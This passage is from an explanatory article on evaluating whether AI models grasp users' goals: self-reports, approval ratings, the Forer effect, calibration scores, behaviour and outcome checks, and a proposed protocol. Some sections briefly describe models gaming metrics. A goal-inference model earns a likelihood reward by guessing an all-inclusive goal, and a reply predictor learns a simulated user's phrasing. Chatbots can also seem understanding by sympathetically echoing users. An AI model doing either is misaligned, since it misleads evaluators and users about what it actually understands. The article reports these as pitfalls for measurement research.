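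The ranking is reversed because model B makes the same mistakes as the students, not just because some reports are wrong. If both models' mistakes were unrelated to the students', a model that was right about a share q of the students would match a share 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) of the reports, or 0.3 + 0.4q. This rises with q, so the more accurate model would always score higher. Model B would match only about 56 reports, compared with model A's 62.

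Asking the students again might not expose the problem. If their mistakes were random, only about 58 percent would give the same answer twice (0.7² + 0.3²), and the researcher could see that the answers were unreliable. But students who prefer to think of themselves as eager to learn may give the same wrong answer every time. Their consistency would be 100 percent, and dividing by it would leave both models' scores unchanged.

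Real models could resemble model B. Nisbett and Bellows's observers reproduced readers' mistaken explanations without seeing the file, presumably because both groups had the same ideas about what influences people. Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so they may well pick up the same ideas. ThoughtTrace also asked its models to answer in the user's voice, which rewards predicting what the user would write. Training models to raise such a score would encourage them to repeat users' misunderstandings of themselves.

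### When a model disagrees with the user

We can't use the example to defend every model that scores badly. We know that model A is right about 80 students only because we assumed it in the example. A researcher with only the reports would see 62 matches and 38 mismatches, and a model that often misunderstood students could produce the same result.

Even if the researcher knew that 70 of the reports were right, they couldn't tell which model was better, and in practice they wouldn't know that number. If the model with 62 matches matched only correct reports, it would also be right about the 30 students who misreported their goals, for a total of 92. If it matched all 30 wrong reports and only 32 correct ones, it would be right about 32 students. Model B's 90 matches could mean anywhere from 60 to 80 correct guesses.

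The studies that found people wrong about themselves all had other evidence to check the reports against. Nisbett and Wilson knew that the stockings were identical. Johansson and Wu had a record of what people had originally chosen, and Vazire had test results. Without such evidence, a claim that the model's guess is more accurate than the user's report is impossible to refute, because its supporters can count every disagreement as the user's mistake.

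The person applying for jobs might deny that their manager has anything to do with it. That denial wouldn't prove the model wrong, since nearly all the passers-by denied that position had influenced them. But the applicant would also deny it if the model had made a mistake. If the applicant then turned down a better-paid job under an equally controlling manager, that would be some independent evidence for the model's guess.

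## Asking users whether the model's guess is right

A job applicant who reports wanting a higher salary might change their answer after reading a model's guess that they want to get away from their manager. Zhu and colleagues propose adding the user's judgement of each guess to the measurement, so that a model could get credit for an insight the user had not voiced. A user's judgement of a guess they have seen is called an approval rating.

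One of their examples shows the appeal of asking users. GPT-4 with voting guessed that the owner of the portable charger wanted to be self-reliant and prepared, and to avoid being left with a dead battery. The guess scored poorly against the owner's own report, but the owner might well have said it was right if asked.

### Reporting a goal and agreeing with one

A user judging a guess only has to decide whether it fits, and many guesses can fit at once, whereas a user reporting a goal has to pick it out from everything they might have wanted. For example, a user planning a week of dinners might report only that they wanted to eat better, but might say yes to all three if asked whether they also wanted to save money, save time or try something new. An approval rate of 76 percent is therefore much easier to reach than a 76 percent match with independent reports.

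Seeing a guess can also change the user's answer. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A user who had hardly thought about money may read "wants to save money", remember leaving out the salmon and conclude that the guess is right. The studies of choice blindness found that people can defend choices they never made, so they can presumably also find reasons for a goal they never had.

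Approval ratings are also less practical, because each one applies only to the guess the user saw, so researchers need new ratings for every new model. By contrast, they can score any number of models against one set of users' own reports, including models released years later.

### Statements inferred from 200 emails

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes GUM, a system that turns records of what someone does on a computer into statements about that person. GUM gives each statement a confidence from 1 to 10. When new evidence arrives, it retrieves related earlier statements and revises them. In one example, a user looks at ice cream recipes while writing and later sends some to a colleague during a meeting. GUM merges the two observations into the statement that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, and raises its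 confidence from 6 to 10.

For the main test, 18 people each exported the last 200 emails from their primary inbox. The full system, which ran on Llama 3.3, now an old model, inferred statements about each person from these emails. Two stripped-down versions did the same, one without retrieval and one without retrieval or revision. Each person then marked 30 statements as true or false, ten from each version.

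Participants marked 76 percent of the full system's statements as true, compared with 73 percent for the version without retrieval and 74 percent for the version without either step. These differences were not statistically significant. Shaikh and colleagues give the 76 percent little weight, because a system can be accurate by producing trivial statements, such as that the user is using their computer. Some of the statements that participants marked as true are nearly as trivial, such as one that the user is aware that investments can lose money. Another statement they marked as true, that the user is annoyed by notifications from the website Academia.edu, is far more informative because it would be false of most people.

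### The Brier score

Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the system was more confident in the statements that users marked as true. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of statements, pᵢ is the system's confidence in statement i, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the user marked the statement true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. A system that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

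The full system scored 0.17 and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. The version without either step gave no confidences. With a margin of error of 0.03, the full system's score is not clearly better than the 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24) that a forecaster would get by giving every statement the same confidence of 76 percent. The gap between the two versions is large mostly because 0.36 is a poor score, worse than always answering 0.5 would have earned.

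The comparison is a little unfair to the system, because the constant forecaster has to know in advance that users will accept 76 percent of the statements. The system's confidences also contained some real information, as users accepted every statement to which it gave the highest confidence. The reason this hardly improved the score becomes clearer when we split the score into three parts:

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

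Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the share of statements at that level that users accepted. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share, ȳ. The last term is the constant forecaster's score, here 0.18. A system with good resolution can still fail to beat the constant forecaster if its confidences are consistently too low. Shaikh and colleagues report that nearly all of the calibration error came from underconfidence.

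Shaikh and colleagues then let the system record five people's screens over five days. These users accepted 79 percent of the statements, but the Brier score was 0.28. The researchers call the system calibrated in this study as well, but a constant forecast of 79 percent would have scored better, at 0.17, and so would a constant 50 percent, at 0.25. The approval figure is also hard to trust, because the five users knew the researchers directly or through acquaintances and may have been reluctant to call the statements wrong.

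Rankings separated the versions better than true-or-false marks did. When the 18 email users compared the versions in pairs, the full system won 62 percent of its comparisons, the version without retrieval 46 percent and the version without either step 42 percent. The full system's lead was statistically significant. Comparisons let users favor the more informative of two true statements. They don't show why users preferred a statement, though, and some users may have preferred statements only because they were better written or more pleasant to read.

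### Forer's personality sketch

One of the email users suggested that people use the system instead of asking for zodiac signs. More than 70 years earlier, in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) got about the same rate of approval with statements taken largely from an astrology book.

The 39 students in Forer's introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, personal characteristics and secret hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and Forer used a scheduled quiz as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that nobody would notice. The students rated the questionnaire and the sketch from 0 to 5, then marked each of the sketch's 13 statements as true, false or uncertain.

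On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, or 78 percent. All but five students gave the sketch a 4 or a 5. Nearly everyone (38 students) agreed that they tended to be self-critical. The sketch also described them as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, which is hard to deny, and 34 agreed.

If the students had swapped sketches, the shuffled-pair baseline would also have been 78 percent, leaving a gain of zero. GUM's users rejected specific mistakes, including statements that the system had based on a phishing email, so its statements weren't necessarily as uninformative as the sketches. But a 76 percent approval rate doesn't measure how much the system knew about each person. Showing each user some of the statements about the other 17 would have helped to measure that.

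Forer argues that people recognise a common trait in themselves without noticing that others share it, because they have no standard for comparison. He also warns that overall ratings are more misleading than ratings of single statements. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Similarly, GUM's users rated its statements 6.47 out of 7 for accuracy overall, although they had rejected about a quarter of them when judging each one individually.

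People also rate vague descriptions of themselves as accurate when the supposed judge is a computer. In the experiments in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, all participants answered dummy personality questions and received the same vague report, supposedly written for them by an algorithm. On average, they rated its accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

Praise that users volunteer is even weaker evidence. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) studied Chinese social media users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Many of those who gave an opinion called it highly accurate, some "scarily" so. The study attributes this partly to users fitting general statements to their own lives, and partly to people being more likely to post about an astonishingly accurate reading than about a dull, inaccurate one.

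### Flattery, agreeableness and unwelcome truths

Forer's students were much less willing to accept some statements than others. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic, and only 18 agreed that their sexual adjustment had presented problems. People may approve of a statement partly because they would like it to be true.

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) describes an experiment designed to test this. After playing a game, people read made-up predictions about themselves as investors, supposedly based on AI, astrology or their personality. They were randomly assigned either positive predictions (rational, with higher returns) or negative ones (impulsive, with lower returns). *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which covers similar made-up predictions, reports that people rated the positive ones as more valid, personalised, reliable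 and useful. Vanity may be only part of the reason, because people who already considered themselves rational would have found the positive predictions more accurate anyway.

Some people also tend to agree with statements whatever their content, a habit called acquiescence. Researchers can check for it by putting opposite statements, such as "plans meals in advance" and "decides what to eat at the last minute", at different points in a list. Someone who agrees with both may not be paying much attention to what the statements mean.

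Other effects can lower approval. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted GUM's method to ChatGPT histories and showed 18 regular users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The users were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was correct but they wanted it hidden or saw no good reason for the system to have it. A user who clicks "no" under a guess about their health may therefore mean "that's wrong" or "that's none of your business". Asking separately whether a guess is true and whether it is welcome would help distinguish the two.

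### Researchers judge their own profiles

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested a research assistant called MyScholarQA with knowledgeable, demanding users. Users choose papers that represent their interests, and from these a language model infers a profile of what they know, how they work and what they believe. When a user asks a question, the tool proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes a report that follows the ones the user approves.

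Balepur and colleagues first tested the tool without real users. They treated sets of papers as if they belonged to users and had a language model judge the output. According to the judge, 97 percent of the profile statements by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they selected for profiles, were consistent with the papers. They then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each while the researchers used the tool with papers and questions they chose. The researchers found 73 percent of the profile statements, actions and report passages satisfactory. Their complaints included nine common kinds of error that the earlier metrics had missed.

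| Output | Error | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of some papers, applied to the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention that everyone in the field follows | 12.8% |
| Profile | A contrast that misrepresents the user | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Action | Off the topic of the question | 23.6% |
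| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of the chosen action ignored | 22.8% |

The complaints about conventions contrast with Forer's result. These users objected to statements such as "You enumerate contributions" because nearly everyone who publishes in computer science does this. They knew what their colleagues' papers look like, so they had a standard of comparison that Forer's students lacked. Most chatbot users have never seen what other people ask for, so they may be more like the students.

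Users can also be dissatisfied with true statements. In another 8.3 percent of the complaints about profiles, the statement was true of the user's papers but concerned something the user didn't care about. An accuracy test would count these guesses as correct, but a test of whether the model knows what matters to the user should not.

The profile prompt included instructions to avoid flattery and statements that would apply to many authors, and to explain how the user differed from most researchers. This probably made the profiles less like horoscopes. It may also have caused some of the false contrasts, since a model that has to name a difference may invent one.

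Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four language models could predict the complaints. For each kind of error with enough examples, they grouped each output a user had disliked with two that the same user had liked. The models saw the same material as the user, along with a definition of the error and six examples. Always answering "liked" would have been right about two thirds of the time, and none of the models did significantly better. The test was harder than predicting ratings in general, because one of the two liked outputs was always the one most similar in style to the disliked one. A model trained on many users' ratings might do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to substitute a ready-made model's approval rating for the user's own.

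An earlier trial with five users had found the same pattern as GUM's rankings. The five liked the personalised and the generic actions about equally often, around 60 percent of the time. But when they compared whole reports, all of them preferred the personalised ones. (They could probably tell which these were, because the tool highlights tailored passages.)

### Feeling understood and being understood

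Users' reactions to a guess don't always match how specific or accurate it is. One participant whose screen GUM recorded read a guess that they might be stressed by a large number of unread emails and said, "I felt so validated by that", though the guess would fit many people with a full inbox. Another participant said, "What's so special about this? It's just me" after reading correct facts about themselves, such as where they worked.

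Riehm uses the term "felt understanding" for a person's sense that a partner grasps their thoughts and concerns. Demonstrated understanding is what the partner states about the person, in a form that someone can check against the person's own account. An approval rating mixes the two, because the user judges a specific statement but may rate it more generously if the chatbot has been warm and attentive.

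Riehm proposes measuring felt and demonstrated understanding on the same three-point scale. During a conversation, the user writes down something they are thinking or feeling. Without seeing the note, the partner records what they think the user is conveying. The user then rates how well they believe the partner understood, and independent raters score the partner's record against the note. Suppose a user rates a chatbot's understanding of four thoughts as 2, 2, 1 and 2, while the raters give 1, 0, 1 and 1. Felt understanding averages 1.75 and demonstrated understanding 0.75, so the user overestimates the chatbot's understanding by one point.

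An approval rating alone would not reveal this gap. A chatbot could widen it by repeating the user's words in a sympathetic tone, without making any guess. Riehm's article is theoretical and mainly about close relationships, so it gives no estimate of how large the gap is for chatbots.

### Better ways to ask

Researchers can keep the advantage Zhu and colleagues wanted if they collect the user's report before showing any guesses. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 guesses match what users had already reported, and users then approve 30 of the other 50. Those 30 could be insights that users had not voiced, or suggestions they were happy to go along with.

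To estimate how many are insights, researchers can mix in decoys, which are guesses the model made for other users. The decoys should not match the user's report either. If users approve a share a of the model's unmatched guesses about them and a share d of the decoys, then

share of real insights = (a − d) / (1 − d)

This assumes that users approve every real insight, and approve the model's other guesses as often as they approve decoys. If a is 0.6 and d is 0.4, the share is one third, or about 17 of the 50 guesses. For Forer's sketch, a and d would both be 0.78, so the share would be zero. As with the shuffled-pair baseline, the decoys should come from people who made similar requests, or the model will look more insightful than it is.

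*AI and My Values* (2026) describes a study in which participants chatted for a month with a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers compared the values it extracted with a separate 57-item survey. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports that, in the same study, personas built from a participant's chats achieved 77 percent alignment on personalised questions, compared with 25 percent for "anti-personas" designed to be the participant's opposite. Participants could also tell which persona sounded like them without seeing the labels. Personas based on other participants would have been a harder test, because it is fairly easy to tell yourself from your opposite.

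Guesses should also be specific enough to be wrong. Riehm's example of a guess that is too vague is "You are someone who needs honesty", which nobody could truthfully reject. A user can, however, confirm or deny that they went quiet because a remark about their brother had hurt them. Users will probably approve fewer guesses as the guesses become more specific, so a system that improves in this way may appear to get worse unless researchers also report how often users approve the decoys.

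Corrections are more informative than a yes or no. MyScholarQA's users could edit a profile statement or switch it off. If a chatbot user changes "wants to save money" to "wants to save money until the car is paid for", the researcher learns that the guess was close and what it missed. But the edited version is still anchored on the guess, and a user may leave a guess unedited just to avoid the effort. Riehm would also check whether a correction lasts, since a chatbot can repeat the correction in its next reply and return to the old mistake a week later.

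An ordinary chat interface could collect such corrections. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that infers the user's goals from the conversation and displays them alongside it. In a writing task with 20 participants, people who used it spent less time and effort than people with a plain chat window. Coscia and colleagues recommend letting users either state their goals at the start or have the system infer them. If some users did both, and saw the system's guesses only after stating their goals, their statements could serve as independent reports.

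Finally, researchers can ask users to choose among alternatives, so they can't agree with every description. Forer mentions matching tests, in which someone matches descriptions to people. Trained clinicians had done fairly well on these tests, but the tests had not supported the claims of people who read character from handwriting. In a version for chatbots, each user could try to find their own profile among four. One in four would succeed by luck, so if 55 percent succeed, the score corrected for luck is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.40. The profiles should be about equally flattering, and researchers should remove facts that give the answer away, such as the name of the user's employer.

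## Checks that do not depend on the user's report

Self-reports and approval ratings rely on what users believe about themselves. A job applicant who wrongly thinks they want a higher salary will report that goal and probably approve a guess that names it. To catch the mistake, researchers need evidence from another source. They can assign the goal themselves, watch what the user does next, or test whether acting on the guess helps.

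### Goals that the researcher assigns

An experimenter who asks someone to buy a train ticket to Edinburgh knows the goal before the person does anything. The experimenter can then score a model's guess against the instruction instead of the person's own account.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early use of this design at Microsoft, in research that began in 1993. The researchers gave people tasks in Excel. Experts in another room, who had not been told the tasks, watched each person's screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

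The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually uncertain and sometimes confused at first. When they guessed wrong, users often took the bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as proof that they had guessed right, so they gave more advice of the same kind. Researchers who assigned the task can recognise this as a detour, but someone who saw only the screen might conclude that the user had wanted those features all along.

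The experts learned to offer less advice and to phrase it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). The project led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, best known for its animated paperclip.

*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) compares how well people and models guess assigned goals. The guessers saw the screens and actions from existing recordings of people carrying out written instructions on websites and Android phones, and had to work out each instruction. A guess counted as a match only if completing either task would also complete the other. "Buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" is therefore only a partial match for "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh".

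| Guesser | Websites | Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |

Both models are now old, so the gap between people and models may have closed, but the people's mistakes are still informative. On Android, the two human guessers matched each other 94 percent of the time but matched the instruction only 76 percent, often because the recording didn't contain enough information. For example, when the instruction was to turn on the WiFi and it was already on, the person following it only opened the settings, so the guessers reasonably concluded that the goal was to see them.

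*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) tested whether models can find goals that a user has left out. Its example is a user who asks a banking chatbot to pay their rent. The user expects the chatbot to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from their current account and causes an overdraft.

The test used 500 artificial planning problems, such as stacking blocks. In one example, the full goal is to have block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's grip, but the robot is given only the first of these. The model also received the plan that the imaginary user expected the robot to follow, which was based on false beliefs the user held about the starting position. The model had to work out which results of the plan the user wanted and which were side effects.

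Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, did best. It found 75 percent of the hidden goals in problems about planetary rovers, and in 56 percent of those problems it found every hidden goal and added no false ones. In problems about satellites, the figures were 55 and 15 percent. Sikes and Sreedharan rightly treat the score for hidden goals as more informative than the score for all goals, because a model can get half marks on a four-part goal by repeating two parts it was already given.

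They also had models ask questions of a simulated user, played by another model. This raised the share of hidden goals that Gemma-4-26B found in the block problems from 33 to 66 percent, but Qwen's share in the rover problems fell from 75 to 70 percent. These results are an imperfect measure of how good the questions were, because the simulated user sometimes listed every goal and sometimes gave false information.

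Assigned goals make scoring clear, but they are artificial. Real users may have vague goals, change them halfway or want two incompatible things. People given a task also may not adopt its goal as their own. A paid participant told to plan a holiday may mainly want to finish, and a model that guessed this would be marked wrong.

Researchers can use assigned goals to find faults in how they collect reports. Suppose they ask 100 people to look up a library's opening hours and then give them the questionnaire that Lewandowski and colleagues used for web searches. If 40 of them don't mark the search as local, the form or the instructions are probably at fault. This check can reveal confusion, carelessness and forgetting, but it reveals little about vanity, because few people are embarrassed by a goal someone else gave them.

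### What the user does next

Researchers can also score a model on how well it predicts the user's next action. In a chat, that action is usually the next message, which is already in the log.

Jin and colleagues used the private notes in ThoughtTrace to test whether knowing users' thoughts makes their next message easier to predict. Three models read each conversation up to one of the chatbot's replies and wrote the message they expected from the user. The baseline condition gave them only the conversation, and the other condition added the user's notes. A different model then scored how well each prediction matched the real message from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a vague connection and 50 meant a partial match that missed the core.

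| Model | Conversation only | Conversation and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
| Average | 21.6 | 30.6 |

The notes raised the average by 9 points, or 41.7 percent of the baseline. The percentage is large partly because the baseline was low. Even with the notes, the average prediction had little more than a vague connection to what the user wrote.

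The improvement is still evidence that self-reports contain real information, because notes unrelated to users' behaviour would not have helped. One user asked what to do in Paris, received a five-day itinerary and noted privately that it was almost overwhelming. Given this note, all three models predicted that the user would ask for a shorter list, and the user then asked for just the top three things to do.

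Ordinary notes would probably help less, for two reasons. Jin and colleagues included only cases where a model had rated the notes at least 4 out of 5 for informativeness. Some notes about a reply may also have been written after the user's next message and partly describe that message. Researchers could give the models another user's notes to check whether the benefit comes from knowing about this particular user.

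Accurate notes can make predictions worse. A beginner learning the piano noted that the chatbot's reply had too many bullet points. Gemini then predicted that the user would complain about the formatting, but the user instead steered the advice back to classical music and jazz. The annoyance was presumably real, but the user didn't act on it, so a test based only on behaviour would miss thoughts like this one.

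### Predicting behaviour without understanding the goal

Models can learn to predict replies directly. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026), Zeng, Das and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write a draft, predict the user's reply to it and revise the draft if the predicted reply was dissatisfied. The user saw only the final version. During training, a larger model simulated the user and replied to each draft, and Qwen3-8B learned from those replies.

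The word overlap between predicted and actual replies (F1, on a scale from 0 to 100) was 19.7 for mathematics, 43.8 for coding and 35.8 for writing. A version with the same reward but no training on users' replies scored 14.0, 12.8 and 15.8. Training on replies also improved task results in all six comparisons, although several gains were small enough to be due to chance.

A model can raise such a score by learning how a particular simulated user tends to phrase things. For example, it could learn that the user usually complains about missing details, without working out why the user needs them. Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a study with real users.

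Simple patterns can also make real users' behaviour easy to predict. More than half of the messages in ThoughtTrace built on the previous task, so a model that always predicted some kind of follow-up would often be right. A high score for predicting behaviour therefore needs a baseline, just as a high score for matching users' reports does.

Different goals can also lead to the same action. Someone who chooses pasta for dinner may want to save money or time. The standard way to reason from actions to goals is Bayes' rule:

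P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given an action, is proportional to how likely that goal makes the action, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. Suppose a user is equally likely to want to save money or to save time, and has an 80 percent chance of choosing pasta with either goal. Choosing pasta leaves both probabilities at 50 percent. If the user instead picks a cheap stew that takes three hours, and the chance of that choice is 60 percent if they want to save money and 10 percent if they want to save time, the probability that they want to save money rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. Researchers should look for choices that are more likely under some candidate goals than others, and offer users such choices if they don't encounter them otherwise.

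A guess that is too broad can also fit everything the user does. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer a person's goal in a simulated home and rewarded them for goals that made the person's actions likely. A model could earn a high likelihood reward by guessing a goal that included every object, because picking up any object would then fit it. To prevent this, the researchers also had a language model judge how plausible each goal was in the first place.

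Behaviour is most useful for exposing reports that describe what users would like to want. Suppose a user reports wanting to learn programming but asks for finished code ten times and skips every explanation. The report may be flattering, or the user may have a deadline that day and intend to learn later. Researchers should record the behaviour before the chatbot acts on its guess, or they risk the false confirmation that misled Microsoft's experts.

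### Whether acting on the guess helps

Companies usually want models to understand users so that the models can help them, and researchers can test directly whether a model's guesses about users' goals do help. The strongest test is to randomly assign users to either a chatbot that acts on its guesses or the same chatbot without them, and compare the results.

Das, Demberg and Feit made a related comparison in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (November 2026). They had 114 people monitor four simulated delivery drones and click on readings that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told people about most or only a few of the coming problems. Each person worked with one of two voice assistants. One announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other used a model of what the listener already knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, this assistant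 might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce another problem.

People detected more of the problems, and sooner, when they had the second assistant. The advantage was largest when the briefing had covered only a few of the problems. This is good evidence that fitting messages to a model of the user can help. But the assistant was not a language model, and it modelled people's knowledge, not their goals. It also decided which problems to mention and when, so some of the benefit may have come from better choices that would have helped anyone.

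Zhang and colleagues tested inferred goals more directly. Twelve people each completed four household tasks in a simulator, such as setting a table, with and without a helper that watched them, inferred their goal and fetched objects. People were 2.6 percent faster with the helper than alone when it used the small model Qwen3-4B, 19.7 percent faster when it used the same model after MindZero training, and 23.4 percent faster when it used Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model. The last two figures had standard errors of more than 6 percentage points, which is too large to tell which helper was better. The results still suggest that a better model of the user's goal can produce better help, at least when the researchers have set the task.

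A correct guess is useful only if it arrives early enough for the helper to act on it and doesn't keep changing. In a simpler simulated world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around.

Conversely, an assistant's answers can improve even when its estimates of the user's need are poor. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a simulated town in which a question such as "where is Lin Wei?" might really mean "is she free to talk?". The assistant estimated how far the user's real need went beyond the literal question, and looked up more hidden facts when the estimate was high. This added 7 percentage points to the share of unspoken needs that its answers covered. But the estimates were poorly calibrated, with a correlation of −0.33 where good estimates would have produced a positive one. The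 assistant may have improved mainly because it chose well when to look things up at all, so the improvement is weak evidence that it understood the need.

To separate understanding from generally good help, evaluators can apply the shuffled-pair baseline to outcomes by giving some users help based on the model's guess about someone else. If these users do as well as those who get help based on the guess about them, the benefit didn't come from knowing the individual.

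Outcomes can reveal goals that users don't mention or don't recognise. If people who say they want detailed feedback on their essays consistently finish more of them when they get brief encouragement instead, they may have left a goal out of their reports. But researchers first have to decide what counts as a benefit. A student may care about learning, and finishing more essays doesn't necessarily mean learning more.

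### Combining the criteria

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed validating a measurement by comparing it with others. Measurements of the same thing by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measurements of different things should agree less (discriminant validity).

Suppose a model guesses how much each of several hundred users cares about cost and about speed when planning dinners. The researchers also have the users' own ratings, and they count how often each user later asks for a cheaper or a quicker recipe. The correlations in the table are invented.

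| | Reported cost | Reported speed | Requests for cheaper | Requests for quicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed cost | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Guessed speed | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The guesses about cost correlate with the reports about cost and the requests for cheaper recipes, so the model passes the convergent test. But the guesses correlate almost as well with the measurements of speed. The model has probably learned which users are demanding in general and can barely tell what they want. If the correlations with speed had been close to zero, the same correlation of 0.50 would have been much better evidence that the model recognised concern about cost.

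Campbell and Fiske also warned that two measurements can agree because they share a method. A self-report and an approval rating come from the same person, who may make the same mistake in both. If one language model scores both how well a guess matches a report and how well a prediction matches the next message, the model's bias toward certain wording could raise both scores. Agreement is more convincing when the measurements have little in common, as with a written report and a record of what someone bought.

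Convergence can fail even for well-known tests. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods that improve models' scores on stories about characters' beliefs to two old models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement when the models worked with simulated users on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. A hundred real people also ranked anonymised replies in conversations about personal problems, and showed no significant preference for the improved versions. Better scores on the stories therefore poorly predicted helpfulness, perhaps because the tests measure different abilities or because the improvements were too small for people to notice.

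### When report, behaviour and outcome disagree

Suppose a user reports wanting to eat better, then replaces the salmon, lamb and prawns in the chatbot's dinner plan. These are the three most expensive dishes, so a model guesses that the user wants to save money. For the next eight weeks, the researchers randomly choose whether each week's plan favours health or low cost. The user cooks an average of five dinners in the healthy weeks and three in the cheap ones.

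The user's behaviour supports the model's guess, but their report and the outcome contradict it. The user may want to eat well on a limited budget, so cost restricts their choices without being their goal. Or the cheap plans may have been dull. Researchers could test the first explanation by offering lentil soup and instant noodles at the same low price. If the user keeps choosing the soup, they are probably trying to eat healthily within a budget. Researchers would also need more than eight weeks of data, or more users, to be confident that the difference wasn't luck.

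Other patterns suggest other explanations. In the table, "yes" means that the evidence supports the guess that the user wants to save money.

| Report | Behaviour | Outcome | Likely explanation to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The guess is right but the help is poor, perhaps because the cheap dinners take too long |
| Yes | No | Yes | The user's choices didn't test the goal, perhaps because all the options cost about the same |
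| No | Yes | Yes | The user left cost out of the report or didn't realise that it mattered |
| Yes | No | No | The user reported what they thought they should want, and the model repeated it |
| No | Yes | No | The choices had another cause, such as a fixed budget |
| No | No | Yes | The help works for another reason, perhaps because cheap dinners are also quick |

If all three contradict the guess, the model is probably wrong, and its developers shouldn't blame the user's lack of self-knowledge.

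### A protocol for one evaluation

The following experiment tests whether a model understands what people want from a week of dinners. It needs 400 users who were already going to ask a chatbot for a weekly dinner plan.

1. Define the mental state. Here it is what the user wants the plan to achieve at the moment they send their first message. Write down six goals in advance, such as low cost, speed and health, and have users rate each from 0 to 10. Leave out the causes of these goals and the user's broader aims in life, which need separate questions.

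2. Collect the report before showing any guess. Ask a random half of the users for their ratings immediately after they send the first message and before the chatbot replies. Give the model only that message, so that it has no evidence from later in the conversation. Comparing the two halves' later messages will show whether the questions changed how people used the chatbot.

3. Repeat part of the report later. The next day, show 60 of the 200 users their original message and ask what they wanted when they sent it. Their two sets of ratings show how consistent the reports are.

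4. Fix the baselines before looking at any scores. Match each guess with the reports of other users who asked for dinner plans. Calculate what a perceiver would score by giving everyone the average ratings from a separate group of users. Have people guess from the same messages too, so that there is a human score for comparison.

5. Score the guesses. Subtract the average user's ratings from both the guess and the report, and correlate what remains across all users and goals. Make this the main result, and give its margin of error. Report the score for the most unusual fifth of users separately, along with the average size of the errors, which a correlation can hide.

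6. Add one independent check. Randomly give half of all 400 users a plan based on the model's guess about them, and give the other half a plan based on its guess about another user. Both plans must respect everything the user explicitly asked for, including allergies, and nobody should know which kind they received. Then count the dinners that each user cooks that week, using photographs instead of asking how useful the plan was. If the number varies between users with a standard deviation of two, the study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.56 dinners.
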